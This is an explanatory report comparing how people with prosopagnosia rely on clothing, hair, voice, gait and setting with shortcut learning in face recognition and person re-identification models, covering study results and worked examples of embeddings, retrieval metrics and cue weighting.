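# Do recognition models fall back on clothing, hair, voice and context as people with face blindness do?

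## What are face blindness and shortcut learning, and why compare them?

Prosopagnosia, or face blindness, is a severe difficulty in recognising people by their faces despite otherwise adequate vision. Someone with the condition can see that they are looking at a face, but cannot tell whose it is or whether they have seen it before. They rely instead on hair, clothing, gait, voice and setting, and make mistakes when these change. Shortcut learning is a machine learning term for something that looks rather similar, in which a model gets the right answer by using a rule its developers never intended. For example, a program that seems to recognise a person may really have matched a coat. Judging whether the resemblance is more than superficial requires knowing how recognition normally works in people and in models.

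### Whole faces and pieces of faces

Most people take in a face as a whole, integrating the eyes, nose, mouth and other features into a single percept instead of examining them one at a time. Psychologists call this holistic processing. The evidence comes mainly from three effects. Turning a face upside down makes it much harder to recognise (the inversion effect). People identify a face they have learned more accurately from the whole face than from an isolated part (the part-whole effect). And when an experimenter joins the top half of one face to the bottom half of another, viewers see a new, third face (the composite effect). *Investigating the Time Course of Part-Based and Holistic Processing in Face Perception* describes a version with celebrity faces in which participants had great trouble naming the person in the top half. Sliding the two halves out of line removes the illusion.

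Leong, Ismail and Estudillo (2025), in *Persistent task-specific impairment of holistic face processing in acquired prosopagnosia*, ran all three experiments on 15 people with ordinary face recognition. These participants got 84% right with upright faces and 59% with inverted ones, 80% with whole faces and 73% with parts, and 88% with misaligned halves and 78% with aligned ones. Earlier work had found only weak correlations, or none, between these effects. A patient known as DS, who lost the ability to recognise faces after a stroke, had an abnormal inversion effect (25% right with upright faces, 38% with inverted ones), but DS's part-whole and composite effects did not differ reliably from those of the comparison group. The pattern was the same four years later. "Holistic" is therefore a label for several abilities, and a person can lose one and keep another.

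The most influential account of face recognition, which the psychologists Bruce and Young proposed in 1986, divides it into stages. The viewer first encodes the structure of the face, then compares it with remembered faces. A match makes the face feel familiar and lets the viewer recall what they know about the person, including the name. Later versions, according to the review *Prosopagnosia* (2016), add the voice as a parallel route to the same knowledge. This would explain how someone can walk past their own sister and then recognize her as soon as she speaks.

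Prosopagnosia has two forms. The acquired form is rare and follows brain damage, such as from a stroke, a head injury or encephalitis. The neurologist Bodamer described this form in 1947 and coined the name from the Greek for "face" and the medical term for a failure of recognition. The developmental form is lifelong, often runs in families and shows no obvious sign on a brain scan. *This condition impacts every aspect of my life* (Lowes, McGregor and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual estimates as 1–4% of the population. Those figures depend on the cutoff researchers choose, since face recognition varies a good deal among people with no disorder, and some of those counted may be at the low end of the normal range.

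The acquired form is probably several disorders. In *Imagery and perception in acquired prosopagnosia*, Barton, Duchaine and Albonico (2024) reported on 23 patients they had studied over some 25 years. Damage limited to the occipitotemporal region, towards the back and underside of the brain, impaired the perception of facial shape. The patients who had largely lost the ability to picture famous faces all had damage further forward, in the right anterior temporal lobe, and often elsewhere. So one person with prosopagnosia may see faces poorly, while another may see them fairly well but have no remembered faces to compare them with.

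Neurologists reserve the word "prosopagnosia" for people who can still recognise others, at least in part, by cues other than the face, such as the voice. A patient who also fails with those cues has what Barton and colleagues call a multimodal person-recognition disorder. Comparing people with prosopagnosia to machines is therefore awkward, because the diagnosis selects people who have other cues to fall back on, and nobody has selected the machines in that way.

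"Piecemeal" recognition means identifying someone from separate features or cues instead of from the face as a whole. These may be within the face (a scar, thick eyebrows) or outside it (a walk, a bag). The term dates back to at least *From Piecemeal to Configurational Representation of Faces* (Carey and Diamond, 1977), which found that children under about ten remembered upside-down faces almost as well as upright ones and that simple disguises easily fooled them. The paper concluded that holistic recognition emerges at around ten, but later work contradicts this. *A Review and Clarification of the Terms “holistic,” “configural,” and “relational” in the Face Perception Literature* cites a composite effect, a sign of holistic recognition, in three-month-old infants. The link between piecemeal recognition and being easily fooled by disguises has held up better.

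Stollhoff, Jost and colleagues (2010) give the fullest description of recognising a face piece by piece, in *The Early Time Course of Compensatory Face Processing in Congenital Prosopagnosia*. They propose that most people store how a whole face differs from other faces, whereas a person with lifelong prosopagnosia inspects informative features one after another and builds up a "mental list" for each individual. Sixteen people with the condition learned four faces and then picked them out from others. With enough training and unlimited time they reached normal accuracy, but they were slower. To get 80% right, they needed to see a face for a median of 34 milliseconds, compared with 21 for the comparison group. The two groups did not differ significantly when shoes were used instead of faces.

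The ranges in that experiment are more informative than the medians. Nobody in the comparison group needed more than 47 milliseconds, far less than a controlled eye movement takes, while one participant with prosopagnosia needed 766. Feature-by-feature inspection fits the slowest participants very well but the typical participant with prosopagnosia less well, since 34 milliseconds is also too short for the eyes to move. *The man who mistook his neuropsychologist for a popstar* (Jansari, Miller and colleagues, 2015) describes a clearer case, a man with acquired prosopagnosia who takes an extremely long time to identify famous faces but is as fast and accurate as anyone else when the faces are upside down and everyone has to work from the parts.

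### How a recognition model works

A face recognition system reduces each picture to a short list of numbers and compares the lists. *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (da Hora, 2026), a critique of the technology, describes the reduction step by step. A frame from a surveillance camera holds about two million pixel values. A detector finds the face and marks five points on it, and the software then crops and straightens the face into a small square of 12,544 pixels (112 by 112). A neural network converts the square into a list of 512 numbers, called an embedding. To decide whether two pictures show the same person, the system computes a similarity score from their embeddings and checks it against a threshold.

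The usual score is cosine similarity, which measures how nearly two lists point in the same direction. It is calculated by multiplying the lists entry by entry, adding up the products and dividing the sum by the product of the two lists' lengths. For example, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) are two-number embeddings of length 1. Their score is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, so the system would count them as the same person. If the second embedding were (0.8, −0.6), which also has length 1, the score would be 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, and the system would count them as different people.

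Da Hora considers the crop already a harm, because it discards body, gesture and surroundings as irrelevant. Cropping also prevents a system that receives only the face from using a person's coat or walk, however informative these might be.

Other systems do receive the body. Person re-identification is the task of finding the same person again in images from other cameras or other times. The system gets one image, the query, and ranks a large collection, the gallery, by similarity to it. A common way of training such a model, which Balasubramanian (2026), in *Person Re-ID in 2025*, sets out, uses images in threes: an anchor *a*, a second image *p* of the same person and an image *n* of somebody else. Training reduces the quantity

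max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + α),

where d is the distance between two embeddings and α is a margin. The quantity falls to zero once the stranger's image lies farther from the anchor than the same person's image does, by at least α. Nothing in the formula mentions faces. If everyone in the training images keeps the same clothes on from one camera to the next, a network can satisfy it by comparing clothes.

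Researchers score re-identification with two measures. Rank-1 accuracy is the share of searches in which the top result is the right person. Mean average precision (mAP) is a score from 0 to 100 for how near the top of the results all the correct images appear. Suppose the gallery holds five photographs, two of Ana, two of Ben and one of a stranger, and someone runs one search for each of the two:

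| Search | Positions of the two correct photographs | Top result right? | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 and 4 | yes | (1/1 + 2/4) ÷ 2 = 0.75 |
| Ben | 2 and 3 | no | (1/2 + 2/3) ÷ 2 = 0.58 |

Each fraction in the last column is the share of correct photographs among the results down to that position. Rank-1 accuracy here is 50%, and mAP is the average of 0.75 and 0.58, or about 67 out of 100. A model may have high rank-1 accuracy but low mAP if it finds the one photograph in which Ana wears the same jacket and misses all those in which she does not.

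### Shortcuts and spurious cues

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) is still the standard account of how models come to rely on the wrong cues. Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on the training data and on test data of the same kind but fails when conditions change. In their example, a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but it did no better than chance when the experimenters moved the shapes, because it had learned to classify them by position rather than appearance.

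At least three rules would have solved the original task: going by shape, going by position, or counting white pixels (the moons were smaller). All three give the same answers on pictures with the old layout, so testing only on those pictures cannot show which rule the network uses. Telling the rules apart requires out-of-distribution input, meaning input that differs in kind from what the model was trained on. The network's design matters too, because a convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere in an image, could not have learned the position shortcut.

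Re-identification models can perform much worse on images unlike their training data. Balasubramanian tested CLIP-ReID, which was trained on surveillance-camera images, on nine datasets. Its mAP was 66 on the dataset its training images came from and 8 on photographs of celebrities at red-carpet events and in the street. Datasets also differ in difficulty, so unfamiliarity does not explain the whole drop, and the score alone is not enough to identify which cue failed.

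A spurious cue is a feature that goes with the right answer in the data but is not a stable sign of it. A common example, used in *ShortcutProbe* (2025), is a model that identifies waterbirds by the water behind them and fails when one stands on land. In person recognition, a coat can mislead a model in the same way. A secondary cue is any sign of identity other than the face, and not all secondary cues are spurious. People's build and gait change far less often than their coats, so a model that uses gait has not necessarily taken a shortcut. Deciding which cues count as shortcuts is partly a matter of judgement, and *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still has no single formal definition of a shortcut feature.

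In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) found that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape, meaning the shapes of parts. They suppressed shape, texture and colour in turn, instead of setting them against each other in one picture. Their result updates a claim in the 2020 paper by Geirhos and colleagues that image networks rely strongly on texture and largely ignore an object's overall shape, so that a cat with elephant skin counts as an elephant. Newer designs and training methods reduce the dependence on local shape. The finding concerns objects, not people, but relying on the shapes of parts is closer to piecemeal recognition than relying on texture would be.

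### The comparison

In this report, the main pathway is the source of information that normally contributes most to recognition. The question is whether a recognition model that loses its main pathway starts to rely more on secondary cues, as people with prosopagnosia do, or was already using them to the same extent.

Animals and machines have been compared in this way before. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by the colours of its walls, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and they lost the ability once the experimenters controlled for smell. The story comes from a personal communication, so it is better as an illustration than as evidence. The same method of removing a cue and testing what ability remains can be used with people and models.

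There are different ways to take a cue away, however, and they are easy to confuse.

**Degraded input** means that the face is visible but blurred, dark, half covered or turned aside. Diano, Biesseck and colleagues (2026), in *UFPR-PEs*, tested a face recognition model on video frames of Brazilian politicians. Its rank-1 accuracy was 99.97% on easy frames and 19.10% on hard ones. Some of that gap comes from how they sorted the frames, because they used the similarity between each frame's embedding and that of the person's official portrait. The human counterpart is eye disease, such as macular degeneration. People with this disease have trouble with faces, but doctors do not call it prosopagnosia because the fault is in the visual signal reaching the brain.

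With a **missing channel**, the system is intact but receives no face, because someone has masked it out of the image or the input is only a voice recording. A person is in the same situation when they recognize a friend from behind.

**A damaged network** receives complete input, but part of the system that processes it no longer works. Acquired prosopagnosia is an example. Researchers can deliberately damage an artificial network by switching off units or cutting connections. Developmental prosopagnosia fits this category less well because no working ability was lost. Its nearest equivalent would be a model that never learned to use faces properly.

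Blacking out the face in a photograph is by far the easiest of these experiments to run on a model. But it resembles a person with ordinary face recognition meeting someone in a balaclava, so it does not reproduce prosopagnosia.

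## How do people with prosopagnosia work out who someone is, and how often does it fail?

Research on lifelong prosopagnosia has mostly been done in the laboratory. Of 224 studies of adults published between 1976 and 2022, only four used qualitative methods. Lowes and colleagues, who cite that count, asked 29 adults in the UK (19 women and 10 men, aged 26 to 73) how they recognise people in daily life. All had contacted one of two research groups because they had trouble with faces. In an online survey, they first described their strategies in their own words. They were then shown a list of strategies that other people with the condition had mentioned, and said which ones they had tried and whether these helped.

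To take part, people had to score at least 61 on a standard 20-item questionnaire about everyday difficulties with faces. They also had to score at least one standard deviation below the average for their age on two or more of four measures: learning new faces, telling recently seen faces from unseen ones, identifying famous faces, and the gap between memory for faces and memory for bicycles. One standard deviation is a lenient cutoff, since about one person in six scores that low on any single test, but 22 of the 29 participants also met a stricter cutoff of two standard deviations on two measures. Lowes and colleagues excluded people with autism. They did not scan anyone's brain, so they relied on participants' own reports that the problem was lifelong.

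Of the 29 participants, 20 said they could reliably recognise fewer than ten people out of context. The median answer was seven and the most common was zero. Other researchers, using a different method, estimated that an average adult knows about 5,000 faces. About 35% of participants could not reliably recognise their immediate family out of context, and only 45% said they always recognised their three closest friends when meeting them unexpectedly. The true figures may be worse. One participant who claimed to recognise immediate family later described failing to recognise a son at a local shop, and another would never dare tell her husband and sons that she sometimes does not recognise them.

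Thirteen of the 29 participants also said they mistook strangers for people they knew "very" or "quite" often, and only three said they never did. These failures happened even though every participant had tried between 4 and 13 strategies, with a median of eight.

### Cue by cue

Setting helps by narrowing down who someone could be. Whoever is sitting at a colleague's desk, or in a particular chair in an orchestra, is probably the person who usually sits there. One participant thinks about who ought to be present and works by elimination. This fails when a mother from the school gate appears in the supermarket, or at weddings, where old friends, relatives and the parents' friends are all equally likely to be there.

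Setting can also lead someone to identify the wrong person. Portch, Wignall and Bate (2023), in *Why can people with developmental prosopagnosia recognise some familiar faces?*, asked 23 adults with lifelong prosopagnosia similar questions. One said that when you are looking for someone you expect to find, anyone vaguely similar can seem to be the right person.

Many people with prosopagnosia can recognize someone by voice, and an accent makes this easier. But they have to wait until the person speaks, and anyone starting a new job has to learn dozens of voices quickly. A few people in the survey by Lowes and colleagues found voices as hard to recognize as faces.

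People with prosopagnosia can use build and gait to recognize someone at a distance or from behind. At gatherings, one participant walks away from a person she cannot place and watches how they move, because worrying about the face distracts her from the cues she can use. Meetings where everyone is seated are harder because their gait isn't visible.

One of Portch and colleagues' participants pictures hair first when thinking of somebody. Hair is easy to see and describe, but people cut it, dye it and tie it up. Participants in both studies said a new hairstyle was a common reason they failed to recognize someone, and one person's best friend now warns them of any change before a visit. Relying on hair can also lead them to mistake a stranger for a friend of about the same age with a similar haircut.

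Clothing can help identify people, but it stops helping when they change or dress alike. One participant remembered telling schoolmates apart by their shoes. Another loses the plot of films because they can't tell whether an actor in a new costume is a new character. A health worker could no longer tell patients apart once they had changed into gowns. Rodrigues, Bolognani and colleagues (2008), in *Developmental prosopagnosia and adaptative compensatory strategies*, describe a retired teacher who took her three grandsons to the beach and could not distinguish them because they were wearing similar dark swimwear.

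One participant in the survey recognised a mother at her child's school by the red puffer jacket the woman wore every day in winter. When the woman stopped wearing it in the spring term, the participant could no longer recognise her. The participant then learned that two mothers had the same jacket, and that she had regularly been calling one of them by the other's name. The jacket was what machine learning researchers call a spurious cue, and it failed in two ways. The participant noticed immediately when it disappeared, but she had been confusing the two women for some time because their jackets looked the same.

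Belongings have the same weakness. People in the survey recognised others by their prams, cars, musical instruments and dogs. One respondent struck up a conversation with a man, assuming they had met because the dog was familiar, but it was his wife who had been walking it on the earlier occasions.

Some cues are on the face itself, such as a scar, thick eyebrows or the shape of a chin. Using them is piecemeal recognition in the strict sense, and it requires good light and a person who does not keep putting on and taking off their glasses. Participants also avoid having to recognise people by reading name badges, asking a husband or wife, keeping the conversation vague until a clue turns up, or waiting for the other person to say hello. Several liked online meetings because the software displays everyone's name. About 28% kept written notes, and all of them found the notes helpful. One, who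 worked in a large supermarket, had a spreadsheet on their phone listing colleagues' hair, hobbies and usual greetings.

### Which cues people trust

One participant ranked the cues she uses, putting voice first, then tattoos, body shape, hair colour and hairstyle, with clothing near the bottom. She tries to learn the things least likely to change. This is only one person's ranking, although others also said that clothing, hair and setting were often unreliable.

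A cue has to be available and unusual as well as lasting. A voice may stay the same for decades, but it can't identify someone on the far side of a playground, whereas a red coat can. So a person may trust voices most but still often rely on coats.

The same participant said that couples were easier to recognise than individuals. A petite, athletic Asian woman might be any of several people, but only one of them has a very tall, bearded white husband. Combining features quickly reduces the number of candidates. Suppose that a school has 400 parents, of whom one in ten is very tall, one in ten has red hair and one in ten walks with a limp. Any one feature leaves about 40 candidates. If the features are independent, two leave about four, and all three will usually identify a single person. A combination also remains useful when one feature changes. If the tall, limping parent dyes their red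 hair black, their height and limp still reduce the candidates to about four.

The calculation is too optimistic for real life, because cues often disappear together. For example, someone with prosopagnosia who knows a nurse from the ward and meets her in a shop has neither her uniform nor the setting to recognize her by.

Many of the people Lowes and colleagues surveyed had several strategies and tried them together or one after another. They knew some were better than others and moved on when one failed, which many found exhausting. Groups were particularly difficult because there was no time to go through the strategies for each person. Several participants said their strategies worked better over hours or days than over months.

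### Are voice and body recognition intact?

People's accounts of their strategies don't show how well they use them. Someone may say they recognise friends by voice when the time of the call is helping them. Several research groups have therefore tested recognition from voices and bodies separately, with a comparison group.

The clearest result on voices comes from Tsantani and Cook (2020), in *Normal recognition of famous voices in developmental prosopagnosia*. They tested 22 people with lifelong prosopagnosia and 44 without it. Everyone saw the faces of 30 celebrities, in grey and cropped to an oval to hide the hair. They also heard 30 other celebrities speak for seven to ten seconds, in clips whose words did not reveal who was speaking. Tsantani and Cook left out any celebrity a participant did not know by name. People with prosopagnosia identified 59% of the voices and 51% of the faces,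 compared with 61% and 82% for the others. Sixteen of the 22 people with prosopagnosia identified more voices than faces, compared with three of the 44 without it.

In *The processing of voice identity in developmental prosopagnosia* (2015), Liu, Corrow and colleagues had already found much the same with unfamiliar voices. Eleven of their 12 participants scored in the normal range. The twelfth was impaired at telling voices apart and had not known it.

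Most people with lifelong prosopagnosia have normal voice recognition, but a lifetime of depending on voices has not made it better than normal. This matters for the comparison with machines because someone can rely more on a cue without being more skilled at using it. These experiments measured skill with voices presented alone, so they don't show how much weight a person gives to the voice when a face is also in view.

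Voices are a poor substitute for faces. In *Voice Recognition in Face-Blind Patients*, Liu, Pancaroglu and colleagues cite tests in which people with no disorder could name only about 50% of famous voices, or as few as 19%, compared with a score of 85% on one test of famous faces.

Their own experiment tested ten people who had lost face recognition through brain damage, and the results depended on where the damage was. Voice recognition was normal in the four whose damage was confined to the fusiform region, on the underside of the brain, and in the three with damage to the right anterior temporal lobe. Two people with damage to both anterior temporal lobes had broader trouble recognizing people, including by voice. The tenth, who had damage to both the fusiform and right anterior temporal regions, had trouble perceiving both faces and voices.

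The evidence on bodies is less clear. In *Impaired body perception in developmental prosopagnosia*, Biotti, Gray and Cook (2017) tested 20 people with lifelong prosopagnosia and 23 people without prosopagnosia. Participants saw a computer-generated male torso, with no head, for 0.4 seconds. Three seconds later, they had to pick the same torso out of four shown from a different angle. They did the same task with faces and cars. Guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

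| Task | Lifelong prosopagnosia | Comparison group | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying famous faces | 51% | 82% | Tsantani and Cook |
| Identifying famous voices | 59% | 61% | Tsantani and Cook |
| Matching unfamiliar faces | 45% | 66% | Biotti and colleagues |
| Matching headless bodies | 46% | 54% | Biotti and colleagues |
| Matching cars | 53% | 61% | Biotti and colleagues |

The group with prosopagnosia did worse on bodies, but by much less than on faces, and only four of the 20 had a clear deficit as individuals. Biotti and colleagues also mention earlier work in which 16 people with the condition matched hands normally, and 11 matched torsos as accurately as the comparison group, though more slowly. The fairest reading seems to be that some people with prosopagnosia have a mild weakness with bodies.

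It is also hard to know how results from torsos apply to everyday life, because survey participants mentioned height, posture and a distinctive walk, and a still torso shows none of these. *Impairments of Biological Motion Perception in Congenital Prosopagnosia* (Lange, de Lussanet and colleagues, 2009) reported that people with the lifelong form have difficulty perceiving the motion of living bodies. That casts some doubt on gait as a cue, though perceiving motion is a different task from identifying a colleague by her walk.

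### When a face is enough

Most people with prosopagnosia recognise some faces. Portch and colleagues used a questionnaire to find out whether they do so instantly, as other people do, or by using a strategy. All 23 participants said that instant recognition happened at least rarely, and the most common answer was "occasionally". They also said that both kinds of recognition tended to fade when they did not see the person regularly.

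The same people then took a test with pictures of 100 celebrities and 100 unknown people of similar age and looks. Portch and colleagues left the hair visible because people can nearly always see it in real life. Whenever participants found a face familiar, they had to name the person and tick the reasons they had recognised the face. The options included knowing the person instantly, noticing a distinctive feature, having seen that same picture before, and having seen the face often enough to memorise it.

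On average, the participants identified 42% of the celebrities, compared with 89% for a comparison group of 49 people. They correctly rejected 93% of the strangers as unfamiliar, compared with 97% in the comparison group. They mistook strangers for familiar people much less often than they described doing in daily life, perhaps because a picture on a screen gave them no reason to expect anyone in particular.

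About 23% of a typical participant's correct identifications were instant, though the share ranged from none in seven people to nearly 99% in one. When Portch and colleagues counted only the instant identifications, the average score fell by 29 percentage points, to 13%. They conclude that workarounds considerably inflate scores on famous-face tests, and that the core symptom of prosopagnosia is better described as difficulty recognising familiar faces out of context.

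The 29 points are probably an overestimate. Portch and colleagues counted every correct answer as compensated unless the participant had ticked the box for instant recognition, and the reason people ticked most often was that they had seen the face enough times. Someone with ordinary face recognition might well say the same. The comparison group did not have to give reasons, so we can't tell how many points they would have lost under the same rule. The two kinds of recognition also overlapped, since participants ticked at least one other reason in 97% of cases of instant recognition.

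### Normal scores on face tests

Some people who cannot recognise their own friends do reasonably well on laboratory tests. More than two thirds of the participants in the survey by Lowes and colleagues scored within two standard deviations of the average accuracy on the Cambridge Face Memory Test, in which people learn new faces and then pick them out from sets of three. In other recent research, about half of those who came forward with face recognition problems showed no deficit by the usual criteria. Some of them may be exaggerating, but the tests may also be easier to pass without normal face recognition than their designers intended.

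One reason is the small number of alternatives. Tsantani and Cook point out that recognising a familiar person means finding one match among thousands of remembered faces, which requires a precise description. With only two or three faces to choose from, a crude description is often enough. "Thick eyebrows" identifies the target if the other two faces don't have them, but it would be nearly useless among the many faces at a railway station.

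Another reason is the short delay. One of the people Lowes and colleagues surveyed can do what they called an "emergency recognise", memorising the shape of each feature as one might memorise objects on a tray. The memory lasts an hour or two. Lowes and colleagues suggest that this technique could produce normal scores on a test that ends before the memory fades. The idea is sensible, but the person who described the technique still scored 2.1 standard deviations below average on the Cambridge test and 2.7 below on the test of recently seen faces.

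Response times provide better evidence. Lowes and colleagues used an adjusted score, which is a person's accuracy minus their response time, both measured in standard deviations from the average for their age. One participant's accuracy on the Cambridge test was −1.23, which is low but unremarkable, but their adjusted score was −5.56, so they must have taken 4.33 standard deviations longer than average on correct answers. We would expect this slowness from someone checking features one at a time, and it fits the experiment by Stollhoff and colleagues, in which people with prosopagnosia reached normal accuracy but took longer. The slowness could also be due to caution, and several others in the survey answered faster than average, so slow checking does not describe everyone.

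A similar explanation may apply to facial expressions. In *Impaired holistic coding of facial expression and facial identity in congenital prosopagnosia*, Palermo, Willis and colleagues (2011) tested 12 people with congenital prosopagnosia who recognised expressions as well as other people did, despite weaker holistic processing of expressions. Palermo and colleagues suggest that they compensated by using separate cues, such as the shape of the mouth. However, not everyone accepts that people with lifelong prosopagnosia see faces piecemeal. Tsantani and Cook cite newer experiments in which people with the condition showed normal signs of holistic processing.

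Age may also matter. Dalrymple, Garrido and Duchaine (2014), in *Dissociation between face perception and face memory in adults, but not children*, found that all the children and adults they tested with lifelong prosopagnosia had poor memory for faces. All of the children also had trouble perceiving faces, but fewer than half of the adults did. Perhaps the adults had learned over the years to compare faces feature by feature, though the two groups may have differed from the start.

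Matching faces by their features can fail even in the laboratory. The retired teacher described by Rodrigues and colleagues had to pair photographs of the same person in different clothes and poses. She matched five of six pairs of celebrities but none of the six pairs of strangers. Two pictures seemed to her to show the same person, but she rejected the match because only one of them was smiling. Rodrigues and colleagues infer that she had memorised fragments of famous faces over the years. She might also have named the celebrity in each photograph separately and paired the names, without comparing the faces.

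Some people with prosopagnosia can't match faces even when they take their time. *A neural marker of the human face identity familiarity effect* describes JG, a 20-year-old man who relies on voices and style of dress to recognize people. The paper reports that he did no better than chance at matching faces when given two options, although he spent six or seven seconds on each. With cars, he got 97% right in about two seconds each.

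### Lifelong and acquired cases

Nearly everyone in these surveys has had prosopagnosia for life. Portch and colleagues suggest that they probably get more out of their strategies than people who lose face recognition as adults, because they have had decades to refine them. They also have no earlier ability to compare with. *The hidden identity of faces* (Wegrzyn, Garlichs and colleagues, 2019) describes a 30-year-old woman with normal object recognition and no sign of brain injury who says she cannot recognise her parents, her husband or herself in the mirror. She may rely heavily on voices and clothes, but it would be odd to say she turned to them when her face recognition failed, because as far as anyone knows it never worked.

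Someone who develops prosopagnosia after a stroke at 50 used to recognize faces. In principle, acquired cases like this are therefore better evidence than lifelong ones on whether losing face recognition makes people rely more on other cues. But researchers normally meet these patients only after the damage, too late to measure how much attention they used to pay to clothing and voices.

Some people with acquired prosopagnosia get better without treatment. DeGutis, Chiu and colleagues (2014), in *Face processing improvements in prosopagnosia*, reviewed 50 years of research and found seven studies of natural recovery, four of which reported some recovery. An 89-year-old woman with damage on the right side of the brain was recognising faces again within six months, while a 22-year-old with damage on both sides was no better 40 years later. DeGutis and colleagues think the outlook is better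 when only one side is damaged, though seven studies are limited evidence.

### What training has achieved

Compensatory training teaches people to work around the deficit, usually by finding and naming a distinctive feature of each face. The most successful of the acquired cases in the review was PS, a kindergarten teacher who had two sessions a week for four months. She began with faces whose features the trainers had exaggerated, then moved on to unknown adults and children, and finally to the children in her own class, writing each child's most distinctive feature on an index card. She became better at recognising their photographs and was confident staying with them outside the school.

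Other attempts achieved less. RJ, a 68-year-old man, remembered new faces better if he rated their personalities or learned a fact about each person. But he did no better than chance when the same faces were turned partly to the side, so he had learned the pictures rather than the people. Another man learned to link each face with an image and a gesture, such as miming eating soup for a woman called Sue, and made no progress in 11 test sessions. The review lists eight attempts to teach compensatory strategies to people with acquired prosopagnosia, and none showed improvement beyond the task the patient had practised.

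Two children with the lifelong form did somewhat better. An eight-year-old boy learned five characteristics, such as "wide nostrils" or "freckles", for each of 17 people he knew. After 14 sessions in a month, he could recognise them in new photographs, from other angles and with their hair hidden. A four-year-old girl had similar training and afterwards looked more at the eyes, nose and mouth, even on faces not used in the training. DeGutis and colleagues expect less from this kind of training in adults with the lifelong form, because most of these adults already look for distinctive features.

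For these adults, training aimed at face perception itself seems more promising. DeGutis and his team had 24 of them judge faces by two distances at once, from eye to eyebrow and nose to mouth, hoping they would learn to take in more of the face at a time. After 15 sessions, the group did better on several tests of face perception and reported fewer problems in daily life, but they were no better at recognising a face from a new angle. A woman with acquired prosopagnosia did twice as many sessions of similar training, with 900 trials in each, and improved a little on the exercise but not on new faces.

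## What would count as the same behaviour in a model?

Suppose someone blurs the face in a photograph, and a recognition model then picks a stranger wearing the same coat. A person with prosopagnosia might make the same mistake, but the model could have arrived at it in three ways.

A model that identifies a person by their coat when the face is hidden may have given the coat just as much weight when the face was visible. The coat now determines the result because the stronger evidence from the face is missing. This is standing reliance. Another possibility is fallback, in which the coat gains weight because the face is missing. A third is relearning, in which further training, perhaps on blurred faces, has changed how much weight the coat gets. The effects of relearning remain when the face is visible again.

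A cue's weight here means how strongly it affects the decision. Engineers also call the numbers stored in a network "weights", but those can stay fixed while a cue's influence changes from one picture to the next. *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (2025) describes a system designed to change a cue's influence in this way. It scores face, body shape and gait separately and estimates the quality of the face image. When the quality is low, the system relies less on the face and more on body shape and gait. This counts as fallback even though the system learns nothing new at that moment.

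In people the three are hard to distinguish, because researchers seldom know how much someone used other cues before losing face recognition. *Neural computations in prosopagnosia* (Faghel-Soubeyrand, Richoz and colleagues, 2024) describes PS, the kindergarten teacher, who lost her face recognition in an accident in 1992 and over the years developed strategies based on other cues, such as voices. That sounds like relearning, though she presumably knew her husband's voice before the accident. *Impacts of impaired face perception on social interactions and quality of life* reports that people with macular degeneration try the same kinds of cue, often without success, and the same uncertainty applies to them.

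### A sum of cues

A simple model makes the distinction precise. Let the evidence for a candidate be a weighted sum,

L = w₁ × face + w₂ × clothing + w₃ × hair,

where each cue has a value for how well it matches and each w is its weight. L is in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, and the probability is 1/(1 + e^−L). A total of zero means 50%, and a positive total favours the candidate.

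Suppose there are two candidates, the right person in a new coat and a stranger in the old coat. The face adds 4 in favour of the right person, the clothing subtracts 2 and the hair adds 0.5.

| | Face | Clothing | Hair | Total | Chance of the right person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face visible | +4 | −2 | +0.5 | +2.5 | 92% |
| Face blurred | 0 | −2 | +0.5 | −1.5 | 18% |
| Face blurred, clothing weight up by half | 0 | −3 | +0.5 | −2.5 | 8% |
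| Face blurred, clothing weight cut to a quarter | 0 | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 | 50% |

In the second row the model picks the stranger although no weight has changed, so standing reliance is enough to produce the mistake. Fallback on clothing, in the third row, makes it worse. In the last row the cues cancel out, which is a reason to ask who it is rather than guess. The survey participant who put clothing near the bottom of her list of cues did something similar.

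The sum is a simplification. It treats the cues as independent, but some tend to occur together, such as a nurse's uniform and her ward. A neural network can also combine cues in ways that no sum captures.

### Weight and share

When one cue disappears, the others automatically make up a larger share of the evidence, which is easy to mistake for fallback. In the example, clothing has the same weight whether or not the face is blurred, but its share of the total evidence, for and against, rises from 31% (2 of 6.5 units) when the face is visible to 80% (2 of 2.5) when it is blurred.

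Dobs, Ma and Reddy (2017), in *Near-optimal integration of facial form and motion*, found a shift of this kind in 22 people with normal vision. Participants learned two animated faces, "Laura" and "Susan", which differed in shape and movement. They then judged blends of the two. In some blends, the shape was slightly more like Susan's than the movement was, or the reverse. When the experimenters made the shape less informative by mixing in an average "old" face, participants relied more on movement.

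In the model that fitted best, each cue counts in proportion to its precision, which is one divided by the square of its noise. With the median fitted values, the precision of movement is 12.8 for both kinds of face, while that of shape falls from 34.6 to 7.3, so movement's share rises from 27% to 64%. The support for this model is moderate. It described 15 of the 22 people best, but when Dobs and colleagues predicted the combined trials from the single-cue trials, it did no better than a simple average of the two cues. *Faces and bodies in emotion recognition*, a review by Peng, Kafkas and Lander (2026), describes a similar pattern for emotions, where the more reliable of the two cues can gain influence.

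Cosine similarity can create the same impression in software, because it divides by the lengths of the embeddings. If each embedding has a face part of size 0.8 and a clothing part of size 0.6, a stranger with an unrelated face and the same coat scores 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If the face part of the query then drops to zero, the division rescales its clothing part from 0.6 to 1, and the stranger scores 0.6, enough to pass a threshold of 0.5. This rescaling multiplies every candidate's score by the same factor, so it cannot change which candidate ranks first. Real embeddings do not divide neatly into parts, but an experimenter who looks only at raw scores could still be misled.

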